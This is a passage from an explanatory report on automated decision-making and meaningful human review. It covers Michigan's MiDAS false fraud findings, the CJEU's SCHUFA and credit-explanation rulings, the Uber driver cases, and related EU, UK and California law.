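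In an eight-day randomised test at T-Tech, a newer chatbot did better than an older one on several measures. It raised the share of conversations that closed without staff from 63% to 81%, cut staff time per customer by 30%, and reduced repeat contact within 48 hours from 34% to 29%. Assessors found errors in 9% of the new chatbot's conversations, compared with 26% of the old one's. The test does not show how either chatbot would have compared with staff.

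Airbnb's test shows why companies should count transfers to staff separately from offers to transfer. The share of replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, while the rate of actual handovers fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Zhao and colleagues consider this evidence that the new system was not withholding staff from people who needed them. The result is reassuring, but a steady handover rate doesn't show whether the right customers reached staff.

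### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's customer service act of December 2025, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, the official gazette, 2025), forbids companies to rely on answering machines or similar tools alone. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, and the company may not cut her off because the wait has become too long.

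According to KPMG's *Regulación de los servicios de atención a la clientela (Ley 10/2025)* (2026), the act covers larger companies and basic services of any size, including air passenger transport. Rules for particular sectors take precedence over it, and financial firms largely follow their own rules.

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. That could mean that 95% of customers wait less than three minutes, or that their average wait is below three minutes and many could wait longer. The right to reach a person is separate from the European right to contest an automated decision, at issue in the case of the German credit bureau SCHUFA, so a customer may quickly reach a person who cannot change anything.

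Moffatt reached a person on the first day, so other parts of the act would have been more useful. Companies must coordinate their departments and train the people who design automated tools as well as those who answer customers. They must give each complaint a reference number and, on request, a receipt that records its content, date and time. They must also give specific reasons for rejecting a complaint. None of these duties requires a company to keep a promise that its chatbot made by mistake.

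In *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*, Palá Laguna (2026) described the act as already in force in January 2026. Companies have twelve months after it took effect to adapt their services, so the transition period ends around the end of 2026. After that, authorities can penalise violations under general consumer law, and companies will have to prove they complied.

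## Michigan's unemployment agency: false fraud findings that were hard to trace

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds. Many of the accused had no record comparable to the screenshot Jake Moffatt used to prove what Air Canada's chatbot had promised.

Most of the error rates come from the agency's own reviews. The most detailed public description of the software, MiDAS, is in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court on a lawsuit by four of the people accused of fraud. Much of that description comes from Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent, which drew on the trial court's reading of the evidence. No jury had tested that reading.

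### From a quarterly wage to a fraud finding

The agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff. The system opened to claimants in October 2013.

A fraud case typically began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software flagged benefits that seemed to overlap with wages. The agency paid benefits by the week but compared them with income for a whole quarter, so the software divided the quarter's income by 13 and counted the result as the person's earnings for each week. In Batchelder's example, Mary Doe receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. The software treats her as having earned $100 a week since the start of the year, including the weeks when she had no work. If the job had paid $6,500, she would have appeared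 to be hiding income of $500 a week in January.

The software then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". The other asked why the person believed they were entitled to benefits, and that answer determined the outcome of the case.

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
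| "I needed the money", or somebody else had reported or filed for her | Fraud |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |
| She had misunderstood the reporting rules, given net pay, not yet received her wages, or thought her employer reported them | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |

None of the options let her say that she had met the conditions for benefits. She could add a statement and documents, but the software ignored them unless she had chosen "Other".

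According to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites, most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people didn't reply to the agency's letters. Not replying is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are less likely to reply than honest ones. The software searched six years of past claims, so many letters went to people who had long since found work, some of whom had moved, and their failure to reply was little evidence of fraud.

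After a fraud finding, the agency demanded the benefits back, added a penalty of four times that amount, and charged interest of 1% a month. Batchelder calculated that Doe would owe $3,232 if she had received $400 four years earlier. The agency could collect the debt from her wages and tax refunds.

### What the reviews found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and re-examined its old cases over the next two years. It gave the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and separated the cases that software decided alone from those that software started and then referred to an investigator.

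| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The agency published only percentages for the two groups, so the reversal counts in the table are calculated from those percentages. The total comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

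Earlier counts of automatic decisions showed higher error rates. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, reported that staff had confirmed fraud in only 582 of 7,328 cases, or 8%, after the agency took them back from judges who were due to hear them. A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from a batch of 22,427 software-only cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *State drops charges against falsely accused jobless benefits claimants* (2017). MIRS News Service attributes the 93% figure to the agency's initial review, while Batchelder attributes it to the state auditor and notes that people have since questioned it. If those 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 in the final count, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

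The final review covered only people who had not appealed. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the combined total. These figures therefore describe nearly all of the unappealed findings, whereas the insurers' reversal rates came from the few patients who appealed. The agency was checking its own work, however, and a reversal did not always mean the original suspicion was baseless. The agency said most reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

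That distinction can mean owing $3,232 instead of repaying $400. A fraud finding also requires intent, which a comparison of wages and benefits cannot establish. All three appeals judges criticized the system, and even the two who ruled for the officials wrote that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent.

### Did the investigators help?

The fall from 85% to 44% may not be due entirely to human review, because the two groups of cases differed before an investigator saw them. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency said the staff cases had included contact with the claimant. Most people in the software-only group had never replied. Investigators therefore had more information, and perhaps a different mix of honest and dishonest people.

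The figures also leave out everyone whom investigators cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. Suppose investigators received 1,000 flags and 850 were wrong, the same share as in the software-only group. If they confirmed all 150 correct flags and 118 of the wrong ones, 44% of their fraud findings would be wrong, but they would have cleared 732 innocent people, or 86% of those wrongly flagged. The share of wrong findings would also be 44% if only 440 of the 1,000 flags had been wrong and the investigators had confirmed all 1,000. Only the first group of investigators would have done valuable work. The agency's announcement does not include the number of people its investigators cleared, so there is no way to tell from the reversal rates which group Michigan's investigators resembled.

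The reasons for the reversals are more informative. The agency listed them in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had reviewed 14,454 staff cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. (Associated Press (2017) gave the rate as 44% on the same day.)

| Reason for reversing a staff case | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
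| It reached the claimant and obtained new information | 15% |
| It had received information after the original decision | 7.5% |
| It had not overpaid the claimant | 5% |
| The hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging accounts for about 4,950 of these reversals. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. An investigator who accepted $100 a week as Doe's income could read the rest of her file carefully and still reach the wrong answer. Such an error may not have been automation bias, because averaging was the agency's own practice until the Department of Labor disallowed it, and an investigator who followed instructions would have made the same error by hand.

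Some people whose cases the agency reversed for this reason may have worked while claiming benefits. The agency cleared them unless the employer supplied week-by-week wage figures, which it said employers often would not do. It had asked for this evidence only after imposing the penalty.

In 15% of the remaining reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which implies that investigators would have prevented some errors if they had tried harder to make contact the first time. The people whose fraud findings were not reversed may also include honest claimants whom the agency could not reach.

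### Why people could not find the mistake

Patti Cahoo discovered that she owed $34,475 when she read her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy. Kristin Mendyk found out about her $32,758 debt when she applied for benefits again three years later. By then, the state had seized her tax refunds and garnished her wages. Both women had missed the 30-day deadline for challenging the finding.

The software posted letters to the last address on file or sent an email that asked the person to check her online account but did not mention fraud. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable. According to Batchelder, the agency did not follow these up and never posted many others. The agency's determination arrived as three letters in separate envelopes, and none mentioned the others. One accused the person of having "intentionally misled and/or concealed information", another gave a reason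 why she had been ineligible, and the third demanded the money. The last two had the same case number, but the accusation had a different one.

Federal investigators found that the questionnaires and fraud notices did not clearly state why the agency was suspicious. The trial court thought the notices adequately described why the agency believed it had overpaid, but held that this information came too late. Even a claimant who knew the employer and the dates could have struggled to discover that the software had assigned her March wages to January.

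A claimant accused of fraud could call the number on the letter, but the state auditor found that the agency left more than 90% of such calls unanswered. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors also told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. Calls remained hard to audit for years. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020) reports that in a follow-up audit covering August 2018 to June 2019, the agency had no data showing what happened to 244,725 of 311,186 calls.

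An appeal did not necessarily reveal the error either. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), which reports on the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016). Batchelder writes that people arrived at hearings without knowing what they had to disprove, because nobody there could consult MiDAS and the agency had no paper file. Later the agency sent its reasons privately to the judges, and when some objected, it took those judges off fraud appeals.

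The agency already had some of the missing evidence. Government Technology, a trade publication, found appeals from 2014 in which claimants showed judges records they had already submitted but the agency had not considered. In one decision that July, the judge blamed the system's "inability to read fact-finding information". Two months earlier, the contractor CSG Government Solutions had reported that staff were working through income cases converted from the old computer system. A wrong finding could therefore come from an employer's report, the conversion, the averaging rule, the questionnaire or the software that ignored the reply, and the final notice looked much the same in each case.

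Agency teams drafted the forms and set the policies, while contractors helped turn them into software. Years later, the agency still had trouble making the software apply the rules correctly. Auditors found that it had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and had not programmed its fraud detection correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The low penalties favoured the accused and may have cost the state $840 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency partly agreed with the finding in its reply, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), and pointed to the demands of the pandemic. In November 2022, it had chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS.

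### Suing the state, its officials and its contractors

In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced that it had settled a federal suit by formally committing to reforms it had made since August 2015. In August 2017 it was refunding $20.8 million. The state had dropped criminal charges and arrest warrants against 186 people the month before.

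Grant Bauserman wanted damages as well as his money back. He had received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015, before the dispute was resolved. In September the agency concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned his money.

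Bauserman sued the agency that month, for himself and others. The courts then spent nearly seven years on whether he could bring the case. An appeals court ruled that he had sued too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court reversed this in 2019. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy exists. The vote was 4–3, and about 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the allegations were true.

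Cahoo, Mendyk and others instead sued three contractors and nineteen members of the agency's staff in federal court in 2017. The trial judge refused to let them represent everyone the software had accused, partly because the outcome would depend on whether each person had received the notices. The delivery failures that had hidden the errors therefore also made it harder for people to sue as a group.

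By 2021 only two officials remained in the case. Sharon Moffett-Massey had become the agency's director six months after the launch, and Stephen Geskey had taken over its policy group around the time of the launch. In June 2023 the appeals court gave both qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The majority found no earlier case close enough to establish that the questionnaires and notices violated the four plaintiffs' rights, given that they lost money only months or years later and could have appealed in the meantime. It dismissed the complaints about undelivered letters because nobody had produced evidence connecting either official with their delivery.

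In March 2021, the trial judge dismissed one plaintiff's claims against the contractors FAST Enterprises and CSG but allowed the other plaintiffs' claims to continue. He declined to reconsider that decision in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022). Neither decision established that a contractor had done anything wrong. The claims against two contractors were still pending when the appeals court ruled on the claims against the officials.

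### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a large and obvious harm, each person's share may still be too small or too unclear to justify blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame for the whole system.

Many people contributed to Michigan's fraud findings. One manager led the modernisation project, and another headed the team that drafted the questionnaire and notices. Contractors helped build the software, employers supplied quarterly totals, and investigators confirmed thousands of findings. The two officials who ended up in the appeals court had taken their posts around the launch or later. Each could truthfully say that someone else's contribution was also necessary. Doe's employer had reported the right total and had not accused Doe. A programmer who divided that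 total by 13 to get a weekly figure could cite the agency's policy, and an investigator could say that the figure came from the system.

Responsibility that is divided among many people calls for a different remedy from responsibility that is hard to trace. If fifty people each contribute a little to an error, better records will only show how small each contribution was, so it makes sense to hold the organisation responsible as a whole. *Bauserman* allows this, because the Michigan court held that the state can be liable for what its agents did, so claimants need not prove which official was at fault. If one person made an important decision but the evidence is missing, better records can identify her. The majority's reasoning about the undelivered letters suggests that evidence was missing in this way, though it is also possible that the plaintiffs failed to look for it or present it.

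The number of people involved does not fully explain the officials' case. On Batchelder's account, Moffett-Massey had a large and visible role. She ran the agency, publicly championed the system, disregarded internal warnings and refused when Geskey advised her to abolish the logic that turned questionnaire answers into findings. Geskey still helped her defend automatic decisions to the federal government. Batchelder wanted a jury to judge their conduct, but the officials avoided a trial, largely because immunity depends on earlier court decisions.

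### An audit trail for one determination

A usable audit trail for Doe could be short. The entries below are invented but follow the procedure Batchelder describes. Doe claimed benefits in January 2010, and the software issued a fraud finding against her in early 2014.

| Field | Entry | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | $1,300 for January to March 2010, from the quarterly wage record; no weekly figures | Did she work in the weeks for which she claimed? |
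| Rule and version | Wage averaging, version 2; name of the official who approved it and of the contractor who coded it | Who decided to average, and which other cases did this rule affect? |
| Output | $100 a week attributed to January; possible overpayment of $400 | Did the software find fraud, or only a mismatch? |
| What the reviewer saw | No reviewer | Did anybody read the documents she had sent? |
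| Time spent | 0 minutes | Did a person investigate, or only approve? |
| Decision and reason | Fraud; no reply within ten days | What evidence was there of intent? |
| Notice sent | Posted 3 February 2014 to her 2010 address; returned 14 February | Could she have known in time to appeal? |

Anyone who read the first and sixth rows together would see that the agency had no evidence that Doe worked in January or that she lied. The sixth row could also record what would have reversed the decision, as Lumbroso proposes. With an entry such as "Would change if payslips show no work before March", Doe would have known exactly what to send.

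The fields are more useful when staff can search them across cases. After federal officials disallowed averaging, the agency could have listed every finding that relied on it and suspended collection the same day. A search for returned letters would have identified people who had not had a fair chance to reply. If the agency had also kept records of the people investigators cleared, it could have calculated how many wrong flags the investigators caught, which the 44% figure does not measure.

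When an investigator handles a case, the fourth and fifth rows need real entries. If the investigator spent twenty minutes on a screen that showed only the averaged wage, that would suggest missing information. Ten seconds on a screen that included Doe's payslips would suggest nominal review, as with Cigna's doctors. The software can automatically record the time spent and what the screen showed, but a person needs time to write the reason for a decision, and a hurried investigator may paste the same sentence into every case.

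The name in the second row would matter in a lawsuit because it shows who approved a rule. An agency that expects to be sued may prefer not to keep such a record, so a legislature or auditor would probably have to require it. The claimant and the judge also need to be able to read the record without the agency's software. Doe's seven entries would fit on one page, and the agency could have enclosed them with her notice, whether or not the law gave her a right to an explanation.

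## SCHUFA: who makes the decision when a lender follows a credit score

People in the EU have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but it is not always clear which company must give it. A German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision, but a lender generally cannot explain a score that someone else calculated. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the score can itself be the decision.

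### A loan refused on a secret calculation

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ, the applicant in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how much weight each had.

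OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU. The CJEU answered more than five years after her complaint, and SCHUFA said it had erased the score by then.

### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts the decisions that software may make alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

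The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result.

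The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a member of staff takes a real part in the decision. A company may therefore be tempted to add somebody who only confirms the output. EU data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines, summarised in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), which require that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

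In OQ's case, the Court had to decide whether the score was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it affected her significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly, so that it can include the result of a credit calculation. The second condition was met because software had produced the score. The third depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

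The Court placed the decision at an earlier stage, where no person was involved, so it did not have to examine whether a loan officer had reviewed OQ's application properly. The loan officer's conduct still matters, because the less independently lenders' staff judge applications, the stronger the argument that the bureau has already decided.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its calculation, because it would not legally have made a decision. The lender might have to explain the calculation but would lack the information to do so. Warren Rajah faced a similar gap between Sainsbury's and Facewatch. After the ruling, customers in OQ's position can demand an explanation from the company that did the calculation.

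National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* notes that the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from lenders' independent decisions. But the ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law, because the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contains a valid exception. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that it does, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

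### How much reliance is "strong"?

The Court set no percentage. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court's conclusion rests on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about what banks do. The same score could therefore be a decision when one lender uses it and only evidence when another does.

To decide whether a lender relies strongly on a credit score, a court would need the lender's refusal rates for applicants just below and just above its limit. A high refusal rate below the limit is not enough to prove strong reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants just below its limit. If it refuses only 10% of those just above, the score almost certainly determines the outcome. If it refuses 95% of those just above, most of them probably had other problems, such as too little income, and the score made little difference.

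Reliance on a score can also vary within one bank. In the German banks that HIIG studied, front-desk staff generally could not change a red light, whereas a yellow light sent the application to an analyst. A bureau's score might therefore count as a decision for applicants with a red light but not for those with a yellow one, and the bureau might not know which light a customer had received. It could ask lenders to promise to weigh other evidence too, but the promise would mean little if they still refused nearly everybody with a low score.

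### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 on what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling, and BAILII publishes the full judgment.

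Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seems inconsistent with a refusal over €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she should have received either a meaningful explanation or adequate reasons for withholding one. The bureau provided nothing more, so CK returned to court to enforce the ruling.

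An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the software is complex.

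The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Suppose a bureau gives a customer 58 points and the phone company requires 60. The bureau could tell her that she would have had 64 points if she had lived at her address for three years instead of six months. If she has lived there for four years, she knows what to correct. Recording what would have reversed a decision, as Lumbroso proposed, would produce the same kind of explanation.

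If the phone company sets the 60-point limit, however, the bureau may know what would have changed the customer's score but not whether that would have changed the phone company's answer. The customer may then still need information from both companies.

CK also had reason to doubt that the explanation was true. The Court said that if the real assessment differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. EU law does not allow a national rule, such as Austria's, that generally denies access when a trade secret is involved. A company can therefore no longer withhold information from a customer just by citing secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ in 2018.

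### The Uber drivers

The SCHUFA case depended on what the lender did with a score. In a dispute over Uber drivers, the Amsterdam courts had to judge the human review itself. Uber's software had flagged four drivers for fraud, and Uber had closed their accounts. Article 22 also applied to the drivers, although they were not customers.

Two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account. WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021* reports that the first court accepted this as human intervention. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the drivers. A note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer (Fountain Court, 2023) reports that the appeal court considered the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act".

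Uber had internal rules that required the team to examine other facts besides the software's findings, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But it did not explain how its staff had influenced these three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the team had decided after talking to them. (The same summary ends by reporting that the decisions were not solely automated, which contradicts the other accounts of the appeal.)

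The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, and nobody disputed that the interview took place. This is a fairly easy requirement to meet. An interview shows that somebody heard the driver's side, but not that the interviewer was prepared to reject the software's finding. Still, it gave the reviewer information that the software might have lacked.

The appeal court held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only decisions that are solely automated, which oddly gave the driver who had received a real review a weaker claim to that information. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Metikoš also notes that the Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The *SCHUFA* ruling later reduced the problem by treating an influential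 score as itself a decision.

Uber said that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that further disclosure would reveal trade secrets, according to Personnel Today. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports.

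In the 2026 collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips without human intervention. No court has tested the allegations. An image caption in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) mentions a fine of €825 million against Uber over Article 22, but it does not give the authority or the date, so the figure needs confirmation.

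### Telling real review from nominal review

The guidelines and rulings suggest five things to check. The list combines several sources, and no single European law contains all of it.

| | Suggests real review | Suggests nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the outcome before it takes effect | The reviewer can only forward objections |
| Competence | She understands what the output means and when it is unreliable | She knows only that a high score is bad |
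| Evidence | She sees the whole file or hears from the customer | She sees only the score and the data behind it |
| Time | She has long enough to read the file | She confirms cases faster than anyone could read them |
| Record | The company can show which outputs reviewers changed and why | The company has a written procedure but no examples |

Time was central to the Cigna ruling, and a lack of examples weakened Uber's defence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the source for the point about timing in the first row, explains that under British rules a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. By that standard, a complaints desk does not turn an automatic refusal into a human decision, however good its staff are.

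These signs describe how a review takes place, so a review can show all of them and still correct few errors. Suppose one lender's software decides alone and is wrong in 2% of cases. A second lender's software is wrong in 10% of cases, and a well-trained reviewer with the full file corrects a tenth of those errors, leaving 9% wrong. Article 22 restricts the first lender but probably not the second, although the first makes far fewer mistakes.

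### British law since February 2026

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The parallel test for law-enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also requires this but covers only decisions with an adverse effect.

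The British regulator, the ICO, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Lenders may now generally let software decide, as long as they inform customers and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

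When human review is only nominal, a company in the EU may have automated a decision it had no right to automate. In Britain, a company is often allowed to automate the decision, but it breaks the law if it uses nominal review as a reason not to offer the safeguards.

In Britain, it is less clear who makes the decision when a lender follows a bureau's score. New CJEU rulings do not bind British courts. The Act also refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", which could lead a court to look at the lender's staff first. However, Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* reports that the ICO proposes a broad definition of "decision", so an approach like *SCHUFA*'s remains possible.

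The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a code of practice that courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027.

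The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) says the guidance is needed because companies apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. That small group may not represent employers in general, let alone banks.

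### The EU AI Act and the proposed changes to Article 22

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

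The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The high-risk category would therefore include many credit scores but not the fraud score in the invented example of the refused payment. Metikoš warned in 2023 that the draft Act gave people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version gives them one when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision.

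Article 14 does not apply yet. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which companies may let software decide alone. Under the present wording, a customer can argue that automation was not necessary for a contract because a loan officer could have read the application. The proposal would remove that argument by letting a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. It would keep the right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states' governments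 must approve the proposal.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Under its rules, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated. The definition sets no minimum review time and does not depend on how often reviewers override the software.

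Businesses that already use such software for significant decisions, which include those on lending, housing, employment and health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the software, explain its use on request and in many cases let them opt out. They don't have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision. But many bank loans may fall outside the rules, because California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy.

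### Does required review protect customers?

Supporters of required human review argue that someone must be able to hear facts the software doesn't have, such as that a parent on leave has a secure job to return to, or that a low score comes from another person's debt. They also argue that a customer should be able to put her case to someone who can answer. This second argument would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than staff.

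Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, disputes the first of these claims in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, protect staff discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it therefore makes flawed software seem safe to adopt. When the software fails, agencies and suppliers can blame the staff who were meant to catch the mistake.

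Other critics think lawmakers often add a person to automated decisions without deciding what that person should do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, treating people with dignity and taking the blame. A reviewer who corrects errors needs information and time, while one who is mainly there to hear customers needs to meet them. Uber's team met only one of the four drivers.

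One reply to Green is that courts no longer let companies avoid responsibility by having an employee sign off on automated decisions. The Amsterdam court treated symbolic review as no review, and under the *SCHUFA* ruling a credit bureau can be responsible even when a lender's employee makes the final decision. But these protections worked only for people who could pursue a case for years. The drivers lost their first case, and the data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. Most customers would have given up, so a company could still benefit from nominal review most of the time.

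The GDPR also addresses part of the argument about blame, because it places its duties on the organisation that controls the data, not on the individual reviewer. A bank cannot avoid liability to a customer by blaming a careless loan officer. It can still discipline her or blame her publicly, as the statements by Sainsbury's and Facewatch suggest.

Green's evidence on human ability is harder to answer. But it applies best to reviewers who see little more than the software's own data, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did, and less well to an analyst who can phone the applicant.

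Supporters can also say that removing the requirement doesn't make software more accurate. Bank of America rejected about 188,000 valid claims with no reviewer. Green would not simply remove people either. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

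That proposal is compatible with a right to human review. The law could require a lender to show, before launch, how many known errors its reviewers catch, and also to let a refused customer speak to somebody who can change the decision. The testing requirement would address Green's main objection, which neither the present Article 22 nor the new British rules address directly. Testing would cost more than writing a procedure, and a small lender might find it easier to stop using the software or to buy it from a supplier that had already done the tests. Results from one lender might not apply to another, because staff, workloads and customers differ.

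## When human reviewers do catch the software's errors

Several of the cases above support Ben Green's doubts about human oversight, but some reviewers do correct software's mistakes. In one well-documented case, staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania often made sensible decisions even though a technical fault showed them the wrong risk scores.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

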